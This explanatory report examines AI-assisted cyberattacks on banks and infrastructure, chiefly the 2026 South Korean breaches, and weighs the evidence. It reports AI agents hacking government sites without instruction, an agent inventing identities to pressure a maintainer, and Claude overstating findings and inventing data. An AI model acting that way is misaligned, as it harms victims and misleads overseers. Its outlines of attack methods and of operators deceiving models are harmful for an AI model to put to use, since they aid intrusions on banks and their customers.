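# AI models in cyberattacks on banks and critical infrastructure: evidence, attribution, added capability and defence

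## What does it mean to say that AI was used in a cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission. When officials or security firms say that an attacker used AI, they usually mean a large language model, a program that is trained on text and code and can write, reason and produce software. "Used AI" can describe anything from a thief asking a chatbot to tidy up a fraudulent email to software probing one company after another with little human supervision.

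In the best-known recent case, intruders took customer data from several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had taken part, and that people could now hack with ease "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Coverage of such cases tends to treat three separate questions as one: whether the attacker used AI, whether the AI made the difference, and who the attacker was. Answering any of them requires some knowledge of how an intrusion proceeds, what the software consists of, and which part of the victim's network the intruder reached.

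### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of steps. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses four: survey, delivery, breach and "affect", meaning whatever the attacker does once inside. The Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's method for testing models on it. Six simple steps are enough to describe attacks on banks and utilities.

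Attackers begin by finding targets. Some pick an organisation and study it for months, reading staff profiles on social media and questions its engineers have posted on support forums. Others scan large parts of the internet and accept whatever targets they find.

The attacker next looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It may be a programming mistake, an unchanged default password, or a legitimate feature that attackers can misuse, as criminals have long done with the small programs embedded in Microsoft Office documents. The most prized vulnerabilities are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about. Most attackers try publicly known vulnerabilities first, because many organisations have not fixed them.

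To get in, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the vulnerability. SQL injection is a common example. Some websites pass whatever a visitor types straight to a database, so a visitor can type something that the database treats as a command. The database may then return records that visitors aren't supposed to see.

The first machine an intruder enters may not hold what they want, so they use the access rights of the account they have taken over to look around the network and try to reach an administrator's account, which gives access to many other machines. Then they copy data without authorisation (exfiltration) or cause damage by deleting files, overloading a service or altering how equipment runs.

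Unlike spies and saboteurs, criminals have a last step, which is to make money from the attack. They can sell the data, demand a ransom, or transfer money out of someone else's account. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker looked for groups on the messaging service Telegram that trade in stolen Korean data. South Korea's financial regulator warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams.

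In real attacks, attackers go back through these steps, often several times. Investigators label what they see in finer detail using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques drawn from observed cases. A model can help at only one of these points, so stating only that an attack "involved AI" gives readers little information.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it can write an exploit but cannot run one. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that connects the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a vulnerability scanner. The harness gives the model a goal and a description of the situation. The model replies with a next action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An AI agent is a model connected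 to tools in this way so that it can work through many steps with little human direction.

A harness and a model are separate products, and the same harness can often run models from different developers. The main technical account of the Korean attacks is *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) by CrowdStrike, the US security firm that traced the attacker's servers. According to the summary of its findings in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), the attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese-developed harness for penetration testing, mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 from China's Zhipu AI and Grok 4.6 from Elon Musk's xAI in separate sessions of Claude Code, a harness made by the US company Anthropic, so the two harnesses and three models came from five developers.

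When attackers mix products like this, a brand name in a headline can be ambiguous. Coker writes that the Korean attacker asked Claude for help in finding buyers, and that GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 ran in Claude Code sessions. "Claude" might therefore mean Anthropic's model or only Anthropic's harness running another company's model. The difference matters for responsibility because training a model to refuse harmful requests has no effect on requests sent to another model. Operators in a campaign against government and financial networks in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan also combined products. The security company Deepwatch described them using a DeepSeek model for the reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the resulting commands.

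Where the model runs also matters. Many models run only on their developer's servers, where the developer can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own machines, outside the developer's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability measured. It also warns that users can remove the models' safeguards fairly easily and that nobody can take the weights back after release. Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may hold records of what they asked.

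Open weights differ from open-source code, though news reports sometimes confuse the two. ARTEX was an open-source harness, so anyone could download the program that drives the model. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), its developer closed the project after the attacks, saying that the tool was meant for security testing and that there would be no further public versions. Existing copies still work after a project is closed.

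The developer built ARTEX for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Attackers have always used penetration-testing tools too. Ten years before the Korean breaches, the NCSC already counted this software among the ready-made tools that attackers use first.

### What the intruder reached

Hackers can breach a bank without reaching its core system, which holds the accounts and moves funds between them. Banks also have many supporting systems for staff, brokers and business partners, such as loan enquiry pages, staff apps and connections to other firms. Coker reports that at one South Korean bank the attacker got into a service that brokers use to check the progress of loan applications, and at another into a system that supports employees' mobile work. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking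 crisis* (Lee, 2026), Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University compared this to coming in through a window instead of the front door, and said this was why the intruders got only some of the banks' information.

A bank's supporting systems can hold a lot of personal data, including incomes and loan limits, but someone who can read a loan enquiry cannot necessarily make a payment. These systems also tend to be less well protected than the central system. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attack, says that a bank that tests only its central system leaves the others exposed.

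Utilities and factories have a similar divide, with more serious consequences. Their office networks handle email, billing and customer records, while separate computers, called operational technology, monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how these systems work in terms of a control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a pump motor or a valve, which changes the level. The sensor then measures again. A loop takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

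In many plants, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) directly runs a machine or process. Operators monitor it and change its set points from a screen. When equipment is spread over a wide area, as in a pipeline or a city's water supply, a central control room collects readings from many sites and sends commands back. An intruder who can change a set point or send false commands may be able to overflow a tank or stop a pump without accessing a customer database.

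NIST advises operators to separate their office and industrial control networks with firewalls or one-way gateways, allow no direct traffic between them, and give staff separate accounts for each. If an operator follows this advice, someone who has broken into the billing department still has to do most of the work of reaching the industrial equipment. But an intruder can bypass the office network altogether if the operator has connected a PLC directly to the internet. Known weaknesses can also stay open longer than they would on an office computer, because industrial equipment remains in service for many years and NIST recommends trying out security fixes on a test system before installing them.

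### A scale of AI involvement

Three levels are enough to sort the incidents made public since late 2025.

| Level | Who decides to attack | Who carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A person | The person, with advice, text or code from a model |
| Directed | A person | An agent, for most of the steps, under goals that the person sets |
| Unprompted | Nobody; the agent breaks in while doing some other task | The agent |

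*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes a finer scale of six levels, based on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from no tools to a system that needs no human in any conditions. In mid-2025 the paper placed most real products around the middle of that range and called full autonomy an aspiration. More than a year later, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, still described most agents as less than fully autonomous. It also separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs, so an agent that runs unattended for a week may still perform poorly.

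Such scales measure how much supervision a system needs during a task. They assume that somebody set the task, which was no longer a safe assumption in 2026. Australia's prime minister announced in September that a model operated by OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to the country's healthcare systems, reportedly without direct instruction (Ghoshal, 2026, *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*). The New York Times then described at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being asked to. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (Slashdot, 2026), which relays that article, attributes the account to researchers and government officials and says the May case began with simple requests to retrieve data.

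The line between directed and unprompted conduct is not always clear. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed from its own testing. An agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Because this was a hacking test, people had asked for some kind of hacking, but nobody had told the agent to deceive real people. Only the deception therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table.

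The level of AI use can also vary between stages of a single campaign. According to CrowdStrike, the South Korean attacker directed an agent to find weaknesses and compromise particular services, but only consulted a model about where to sell the results. Grading each stage makes more sense than giving the whole attack one label.

### Use, difference and authorship

Evidence that an attacker used AI varies in strength. In the Korean case, Lim Jong-in of Korea University thought AI use was "highly likely" because people would have needed weeks or months to carry out attacks on that scale. He was inferring this from speed, and a large, well-organised group might also move quickly. CrowdStrike had firmer evidence from session records, the saved logs of a user's exchanges with a model and the agent's actions. These logs show which steps the AI performed, at least for the sessions that investigators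 recover.

Whether the AI made the difference is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without it. Capability uplift is what an AI model enables an attacker to do beyond what they could do with ordinary tools. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish it from throughput uplift, an increase in the speed and scale of attacks. Lim's comparison of human and AI-driven hacking to a runner and a Ferrari was about throughput. Meyers made the stronger claim of capability uplift. When Moon asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Meyers answered "All of it", and named the search for website vulnerabilities and SQL injection among the tasks that used to require a specialist.

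Meyers also said that poor security on the affected systems let the attack succeed. The two statements are compatible, because an unskilled attacker may have needed both the AI and the poor security. But Meyers's account is an expert's judgement after the fact, with no comparison against the same person using older automated tools, and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks like these. A breached bank also has a reason to blame powerful new technology rather than its own neglected maintenance.

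Attribution means tracing an attack to the machines used and to the person, group or state responsible. The AI products used in an attack are little help in doing this. Lim warned that finding a Chinese-language tool does not justify blaming China, since people anywhere can download and modify some Chinese models. South Korean police made a similar point about network addresses, since an attacker can route traffic through other countries. CrowdStrike judged only that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, without pointing to any government. It made this judgement with "moderate confidence", the middle of the three levels analysts usually use to state how sure they are.

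## What happened at South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026?

On 30 September 2026, an intruder copied personal data on about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest lenders. By early November, 37 financial firms had reported break-ins, and thieves had taken about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some of the smaller ones. Investigators have published strong evidence of AI use for only some of these break-ins.

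### The first week

Shinhan disclosed its breach on 1 October. The intruder got past the login check on a service that loan agents use to track applications, according to *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The service held customers' names, phone numbers, annual incomes and borrowing limits. Shinhan had checked for this type of weakness two years earlier, according to *약한 고리 노린 해킹에 속수무책 은행권…'인증우회 취약' 알고도 뚫렸다* (조, 2026).

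Three more banks disclosed data breaches on 2 October. KB Kookmin Bank said that someone had entered a mobile system for its employees and obtained data on 119 customers, in some cases including encrypted resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers). Hana Bank lost data on 89 customers through a sales support system. The breach at BNK Busan Bank affected 11 outsourced developers. The attacker reached their details through a web page in a mobile sales system for staff, according to 이 (2026), *업무망 전수점검⋯은행권 인증·접근통제 '수술'*.

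Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank said hackers had attacked them too but obtained no information. It is unclear whether their defences stopped the attacker or the attacker gave up and tried elsewhere. Woori's chief executive later told parliament that the bank faces around 200 hacking attempts a day and considered itself lucky to have escaped harm, as Lee reported in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

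None of these banks reported a breach of its core system. KB Kookmin and Hana said that the systems involved were separate from their internet and mobile banking, and that no customer transaction records had leaked. The banks gave this account within a day or so of the discovery, but regulators' later statements about them are consistent with it.

Yegaram Savings Bank, a smaller lender, had the largest leak of the first week. It reported that about 40,000 customers were affected, and Hyundai Capital, a consumer finance company, reported a leak affecting 146 housing loan agents (Lee, 2026, *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks*). By 4 October, the reported leaks covered seven firms, about 66,000 individuals and 2,200 corporate records (예, 2026, *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출*). Smalley reports at least 68,000 people affected at the same seven firms, a figure that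 probably includes the corporate records.

Published accounts differ on how the attacker got in. Shinhan described a way to bypass its login check. Korean media suspected credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries usernames and passwords stolen from other services. That method works because people reuse passwords, not because the login check is faulty. Meyers of CrowdStrike mentioned a third method, SQL injection. The attacker may have used different methods at different firms.

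Accounts also differ on whether the attacker chose these victims. Experts quoted in The Korea Herald's *Some 25,000 customers' info leaked from Shinhan Bank* (2026) thought Shinhan had probably been hit by random attacks on vulnerable websites, while CrowdStrike called the campaign "targeted" at South Korean financial institutions. Both could be right if the attacker picked the country and the industry, then broke into whichever firms had a weakness.

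### ARTEX and the attacker's files

The first public sign of AI use was a web page title containing a Chinese phrase meaning "AI autonomous penetration testing console". The page was on a server that investigators believed the attacker had used against Shinhan. The title pointed to ARTEX, the open-source harness described in the previous section.

Like other harnesses, ARTEX relies on an outside language model. Lee explains that it can automate scanning for vulnerabilities and planning a route into the target, which testers used to do by hand. The attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model behind ARTEX through a company that resells access to models. This detail comes from CrowdStrike, as reported in a BleepingComputer article that Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) summarises.

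Observers counted hundreds of servers running ARTEX around the world, according to 김 and 최 (2026) in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*. Because many other people had the tool, traces of it at two victims would not be enough to show that the same person attacked both.

CrowdStrike had better evidence, because the attacker had left folders of working files open to the internet. On 7 October it concluded from these files that the attacker had used ARTEX mainly to find and exploit weaknesses at the victim firms, in a campaign that ran from late September to early October. CrowdStrike said the AI tools worked "alongside traditional offensive capabilities", and its analysts were struck by how many intrusions one attacker had managed in a short time.

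It is less certain how many of the Korean break-ins belong to this campaign. Coker reports that CrowdStrike traced all the attacks it examined to a single network address but said the total number of victims was unconfirmed. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms, had by then collected 28 addresses used in hacking attempts, some of which had turned up at more than one firm. This suggests that the same attacker targeted those firms but doesn't prove it, because an address used to hide an attacker's traces may belong to a relay service with many customers. According to Lee, police said most of the 28 addresses were used to hide the attacker's real traces.

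### The fall in deposits

Savers appeared to react quickly. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3 percent at the country's five largest banks between 30 September and 11 October, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). The total went from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, a drop of about $15 billion. Fixed-term deposits also fell, by 2.7 trillion won, after rising for five months.

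Park presents the fall as a sign of shaken confidence but offers no evidence of why customers moved their money. The customers whose data leaked cannot account for much of it. Three of the five banks had been breached, and they reported about 25,200 affected customers in total. Those customers would have had to withdraw an average of about 800 million won (about $600,000) each to cause the fall. If the breaches were the cause, most of the money must have come from customers whose data had not leaked.

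The total also covers all five banks, including Woori and NH NongHyup, which reported no leak, so savings moved from Shinhan to Woori would not change it. The starting date was the last day of a quarter, when wages, company payments and money on its way to the stock market can make balances unusual. Some frightened customers may well have withdrawn money, but showing this would require comparing the breached banks with the other two, and October 2026 with the same days in other years.

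### Sixteen firms and a failed inspection

On 14 October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's top financial regulator, raised the count to 16 firms and about 100,000 records. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, names them all:

- four banks: Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan
- four savings banks: Yegaram, Welcome, DB and OK
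- two finance companies: Hyundai Capital and KDB Capital
- two online investment firms: PFCT and Mouda
- two cryptocurrency businesses: Streami and Pravang
- Brightfix, an electronic financial services provider
- the Korean Federation of Community Credit Cooperatives

The evidence was weaker than that headline suggested. Regulators said the same day that they were still investigating whether the incidents were connected, whether one attacker was behind them, and whether the hacking had involved AI (도, *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*, 2026).

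The evidence of AI involvement is strongest at Shinhan, because of the ARTEX console on the server. BleepingComputer also named KB Kookmin and Hana as targets of the attacker whose files CrowdStrike found, and Coker lists Yegaram among the firms that reportedly lost data in the campaign. For the other 12, from BNK Busan Bank to the cryptocurrency businesses, public reports offer little beyond the timing and the type of victim. Regulators may hold evidence that they have not released.

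The FSC also published the results of a security check on 555 financial firms. It found 425 adequate and 130, or 23.4 percent, deficient. The common failings were basic:

- missing security updates
- poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer support
- no round-the-clock monitoring
- weak controls on who can log in to outward-facing systems and what they can do there

Such problems were more common among electronic payment businesses and online investment firms than elsewhere in the industry.

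This seems to have been largely a self-assessment, although news reports called it an inspection. According to 이, regulators had sent firms a 12-item checklist earlier that month and asked them to examine themselves and fix any problems by 8 October. The published results also cover 12 items and run to 8 October. Firms have a reason to be lenient when they assess themselves, and some may not know about every system they have connected to the internet, so the true share with deficiencies could well be higher than 23.4 percent.

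The FSC did not say how many of the 16 victims were among the 130, so the figure does not show that poor security caused the breaches. Still, login controls were one of the areas where firms fell short, and the attacker at Shinhan got past a login check on an outward-facing system. FSC Secretary General Shin Jin-chang called it "deeply troubling" that firms were still failing to meet basic requirements after repeated warnings, including those that followed a large leak at Lotte Card in 2025.

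### From 16 firms to 37

*'철옹성' 금융권 해킹 쇼크…은행·보험·증권 20곳 뚫렸다* (전, 2026) reported that by late October the break-ins had reached insurers and investment companies. The FSC's next full count, covering 30 September to 3 November, rose to 40 incidents at 37 firms and about 473,000 leaked records, according to *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026).

| Date reported | Firms | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|
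| 1 October | 1 | About 25,000 customers |
| 4 October | 7 | About 66,000 individuals and 2,200 corporate records |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records |
| 29 October | 20 | No new total |
| 5 November | 37 | About 473,000 records |

The attacks were not necessarily speeding up. Regulators were using the attackers' known addresses to look for further break-ins, so some of the later reports may concern intrusions from the first days. The figures also don't all count the same thing. One person can have several records, and the November total includes data on firms' staff as well as their customers.

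Electronic payment and similar businesses were the largest group in the November count, with ten firms, compared with four banks. Thieves took about 1 billion won from firms in this group, namely small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic payment businesses and online lending platforms. Most of it came from accounts in which a company pools its customers' funds, such as cryptocurrency wallets connected to the internet, prepaid points and lending deposits. Regulators said that no individual customer had yet lost money. The reassurance that core systems were safe therefore applies to the banks but not to some smaller firms, where an intruder reached systems that move money. The FSC did not say whether the thieves were the same people who had copied the banks' data.

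Reports of what leaked contradict each other. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026), a Yonhap news agency story, reports the FSC as saying that the data did not include names, national identity numbers or account numbers. Another report on the same meeting lists all three as common in the leaks, and says regulators had found no leak of account passwords or other data that would allow fraudulent payments. The second version is almost certainly right, at least on names and identity numbers, because KB Kookmin and Hana had announced in early October that names and identity numbers had leaked.

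A leak of card numbers is unconfirmed and, on present evidence, rather unlikely. BleepingComputer reported on 10 October that the attacks had exposed credit card information, but four days later regulators said they had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. Card numbers are also not among the types of exposed data listed for November. BleepingComputer may have misread the word "credit", because Shinhan's loan service held what Koreans call credit information, which here meant things like incomes and borrowing limits. However, the regulators' October assurance also covered account numbers, and those were on the list by November.

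### The latest incidents

A fifth bank, Sh Suhyup Bank, confirmed on 26 November that a hacker had obtained data on 54 customers, as 김 reported in *Sh수협은행도 뚫렸다···고객 54명 개인정보 유출* (2026). The hacker already had identity numbers and tried them at random on a page of the bank's website where customers look up their own details. At the other four banks, intruders had entered systems that were not for customers. Sh Suhyup took 7 hours and 50 minutes to notice the attack. Trying numbers this way is not in itself evidence of AI use, since a simple script can submit one number after another.

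Around the same time, Shinhan's Vietnamese subsidiary detected a hacking attempt and shut down its banking systems to check them. It found no leak and resumed service on 28 November, according to 임 (2026), *신한베트남은행, 해킹 시도에 뱅킹 시스템 중단…28일 재개*. Shinhan did not connect the attempt to AI or to the attacks in South Korea.

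## Which other attacks on financial institutions have involved AI?

Banks had been among the targets of AI-assisted attacks before the South Korean breaches. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its own software had done most of the hacking. In the autumn of 2026, reports of AI-assisted attacks on financial firms also came from Latin America and India. North Korean hackers, who have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, use AI as well, mainly to deceive people. In most of these cases, a single company or agency holds nearly all the evidence.

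### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. It spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying those affected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) puts the number of targets at about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

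The operators chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Their harness divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of the model, which worked on different targets at the same time. Claude mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. It relied mostly on open-source penetration-testing tools. This was a directed attack because the operators approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to copy.

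Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and the operator needed 5 to 20 minutes.

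The company did not explain how it calculated the percentage. It differs from the share of working time, which for the operator is only 4 or 5 percent at the middle of those ranges. Any such figure also gives little weight to a decision that takes a minute, such as which organisation to attack, even if the whole operation depends on it. The estimate is good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but weaker evidence that the operators' skill no longer mattered.

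Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It wrote that Claude had gained access to major technology companies and government agencies, but it did not report a breach at any bank.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

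Security specialists complained that Anthropic had given outsiders almost nothing to check. Reports on hacking groups usually include indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Defenders search their logs for these to learn whether the same group has attacked them, and other researchers compare them with earlier cases. Anthropic published none, and it gave no evidence for blaming China. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

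The criticism is fair, especially about attribution. But indicators would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, because the records of its sessions are on Anthropic's servers. Tentler's doubt has also become harder to defend. Investigators outside Anthropic got direct evidence of agents working on real intrusions from the Claude Code session histories that Bot Mutiny lists among the South Korean attacker's exposed files.

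Anthropic had a reason to play up the case, since it sells AI for cyber defence and ended its report by urging security teams to use more of it. But it also had a reason to keep quiet, because publishing meant admitting that attackers had used its product to break into companies and government agencies.

Anthropic's later reporting partly addressed the complaint. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, the company's September 2026 threat report included indicators of compromise and detailed analysis of several campaigns. Security experts largely welcomed it, although Anthropic again gave no overall figures for misuse. The report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it does not make the earlier claims easier to check.

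### CyberCartel in Latin America

The main account of the Latin American attacks is *CARLIY0S*, published by the security startup Straiker on 21 October 2026. It describes a criminal group that used AI models against more than 400 banks, payment providers and other financial organisations. CARLIY0S is also the name of the group's attack system. Straiker calls the group Tr4nsHack Team and says it includes known members of CyberCartel, who have attacked the region's financial institutions for more than a decade.

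Straiker got its evidence from the group's own systems. *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* (Smith, 2026) reports that the hackers had exposed their working files through a security mistake. On 24 September Straiker obtained a copy of the group's stolen-credentials database. It held 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses, 903 account numbers, passwords and access keys. *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (Noriega, 2026) says some of the material related to SPEI, Mexico's system for transfers between banks. Straiker also found the group's scripts and model settings, and more than 270 reports on attacks between May and September 2026.

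The group had built its system on PentAGI, an existing framework for automated attacks. One Claude agent set the objective and commanded four others: the first gathered information on the target, the second wrote attack code, the third suggested less obvious ways in, and the fourth weighed their arguments and made the decision. Five agents running on xAI's Grok analysed the stolen data. Straiker also names Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models in the system.

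Some of the models refused some requests, and the system then used a file of attack code that the group had prepared in advance. Vinay Pidathala, Straiker's head of AI security research, told Smith that this file was a backup and that he had seen no evidence of manual work in the attacks. Straiker did not test whether four debating agents did better than one, so it is unclear whether this design helped.

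Press accounts differ on what happened to the 400 organisations. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports "passwords and details stolen from over 400 institutions", and the article adds that the criminals got into individuals' bank accounts. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes attacks "against more than 400" financial targets, while Noriega writes only of alleged attacks.

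According to Smith, the number counts targets, not confirmed breaches, and Straiker did not check the outcome for any individual target. The company is also withholding how many organisations were compromised and how much money was lost, saying that those affected are still dealing with the consequences. Without those checks, any figures it is withholding may be only estimates.

The stolen data does not prove that there were 400 breaches either. The database averages about 11 records per target, and a single breached institution could have supplied every record in it.

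The attack reports need similar caution, because they may well be genuine and still contain exaggerated claims. Pidathala said that AI had written all of them, and he took their number and detail as a sign that the files were not a decoy. Anthropic had found a year earlier that its model overstated its successes in this kind of work, so somebody would have to compare the reports with the victims' own records before treating them as a list of breaches.

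The evidence that the group used AI is much better. Straiker had the group's files, and Smith relays a report in The Information that Anthropic investigated and then blocked the group's access to Claude. This suggests that Anthropic found matching activity in its own records. xAI was still investigating. However, a settings file shows only what a group planned to use. This group's file listed a newer Claude model, but Straiker could not confirm that the model had ever run.

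Straiker has a commercial interest in the story because it sells products that test AI agents for weaknesses and block attacks on them. The web page with its findings also offers a free AI risk assessment. Straiker said its investigation was, to its knowledge, the first to document such attacks from inside a criminal group's own working environment. CrowdStrike had published findings from the South Korean attacker's files two weeks earlier, but it was tracking an individual and made no claim about an organised group.

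### Unauthorised payments in India

Indian authorities reported stolen money as well as stolen data. Their warnings came from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, and I4C, the interior ministry's centre for fighting cybercrime. Indian organisations must report serious incidents to CERT-In within six hours. The two agencies issued several warnings in quick succession, and news reports have tended to merge them.

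CERT-In issued the first on 9 October 2026. It concerned criminals who misused the software connections through which financial firms send out payments. An update in early November listed the types of firm under attack, which Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) gives as:

- non-bank lenders and digital lending platforms
- financial technology firms
- payment companies
- cryptocurrency exchanges

South Korean regulators also reported thefts from small firms of these kinds, without saying whether the attacker who copied the banks' data was responsible.

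The update described a campaign called Crafty Falcon. According to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026), CERT-In was still receiving reports of successful intrusions, some from firms that had already taken corrective measures. In several cases the attackers returned to exploit weaknesses that firms had not fully fixed. They increasingly struck on weekends and holidays, when fewer staff were watching. CERT-In said the attackers used publicly available AI tools that could write attack scripts, adapt malware to a system's responses and carry out large parts of an attack with little human involvement.

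I4C issued its own alert at about the same time, saying that criminals were using AI agents to hack financial systems, siphon off funds and erase the evidence (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). The losses ran to several crore rupees, or at least a few hundred thousand dollars (one crore is 10 million rupees, roughly $100,000). I4C said the attackers got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers, the same sort of basic failings that South Korean regulators found.

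The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) covers another CERT-In advisory, from mid-November. The attackers changed business records or approval arrangements so that the victim's own payment system sent the money. Victims included platforms that pay suppliers and technology companies that support government-linked payments. CERT-In did not say how much was stolen or attribute the thefts to anyone.

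This type of theft differs from an ordinary software break-in. Suppose a company pays its suppliers every Friday. Its payment system checks that an authorised employee requested each payment, that a manager approved it and that the account number matches the one on file. An intruder replaces a supplier's account number in the company's records with their own. On Friday, the employee requests the usual payment, the manager approves it and the account number matches the file, so the system sends the money to the intruder.

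The software has worked as its makers intended, so there may be no flaw in the payment system to fix. Security tools that look for malicious code or strange traffic may not flag the payment either. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) quotes CERT-In's warning that a transaction may pass the usual checks even after someone has altered the records behind it. To catch the theft, the company has to check the record itself, for instance by phoning the supplier on a known number whenever its bank details change. The thief still needs a way to edit the records, which may be a stolen password or an ordinary vulnerability, so firms have to defend against both.

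None of this requires AI, since fraudsters were emailing companies fake changes of bank details long before language models existed. But AI may make the attacks faster. CERT-In said that in the financially motivated campaign against Indian firms, AI agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. At that speed, a firm that compares its payments with its records at the end of each day could discover the theft after the money had gone.

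The Hacker News headline goes further than the CERT-In findings reported in the article. CERT-In described the payments made through altered records and said that separate investigations had found AI attack tools in use against businesses, government bodies and universities. The article does not show that those tools were used to make the payments. The warnings about Crafty Falcon do connect AI with unauthorised transfers, but the agencies did not publish session records, name victims or explain how they recognised the use of AI. Still, the agencies have no product to sell and probably see more incidents than any private firm in India, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously.

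It is also unclear whether Crafty Falcon is a campaign, as IANS reports, or a group, as The Hacker News reports. The tools linked to it include ARTEX, which the South Korean attacker used, and PentAGI, which CyberCartel used. Both were freely available, so the overlap does not show that the cases are connected.

### North Korean thefts

North Korean hackers have stolen far more than the amounts reported in any of these cases. The Carnegie Endowment's timeline of cyber incidents in finance records the theft of $615 million in cryptocurrency from the blockchain project Ronin in March 2022. The FBI blamed Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group. The theft happened eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the group could steal on this scale without today's models.

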